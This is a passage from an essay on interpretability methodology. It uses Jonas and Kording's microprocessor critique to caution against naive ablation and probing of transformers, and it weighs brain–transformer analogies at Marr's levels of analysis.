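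Jonas and Kording found that many of the methods, when used naively, did not produce a meaningful understanding of the chip. For example, if disabling one transistor stopped Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, someone might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. But it could be part of a general adding circuit that only Donkey Kong happened to need during the test. An attention head that seems to handle rhymes could mislead researchers in the same way.

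This is a warning for research on language models because Jonas and Kording could also measure their simulated chip completely and run any experiment on it. Researchers can read and change every number in a transformer, but that doesn't guarantee they will understand what the numbers do.

One reply is that a chip may be a poor substitute for a brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers can describe a chip as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a structure. A method that fails to recover a chip's modules could still find something useful in a system organised differently. It is also uncertain whether transformers have neat modules, since training does not have to produce them.

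Jonas and Kording also criticize the naive use of analysis methods. They recommend testing methods on systems where the right answer is known. Language model research has some partial examples. The board in Othello is known at every move, which helped Nanda and colleagues correct the earlier conclusion that a model trained on the game represented the board nonlinearly. Researchers could go further by setting a small transformer's weights by hand so that it converts information at a chosen layer. They could then check whether cross-layer probes and subspace angles detect that step, and whether these methods falsely detect one in a similar model without it.

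### The level at which the analogy is defensible

Wan and colleagues use a framework from Marr and Poggio that separates the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The comparison between brains and transformers is strongest at the level of the problem. Both have to hold information for later use without letting it disturb the current response, and then make it available to whatever produces the response that needs it.

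At the level of procedure, the comparison needs specific evidence. Traylor and colleagues' model supports it for gating, because changing the keys and queries had the separate effects that the theory predicts. For reformatting, the procedure would be to hold information along directions that have little effect on the response, then move it to directions that affect the response more. Wan and colleagues found this pattern in recurrent networks but only part of it in people. In the tool-calling experiments, much of the information about which tool to use lay outside the unembedding's directions in the middle layers. This fits the same pattern, although the change occurred across layers rather than over time.

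The comparison does not extend to individual parts. Layers are not moments in a delay, early layers are not V1, and the unembedding is not a motor cortex. Evidence that a transformer reformats information therefore cannot settle whether V1 does too. It can show what a convincing test would look like, because researchers can change a transformer's early code and follow the effect through to the response.
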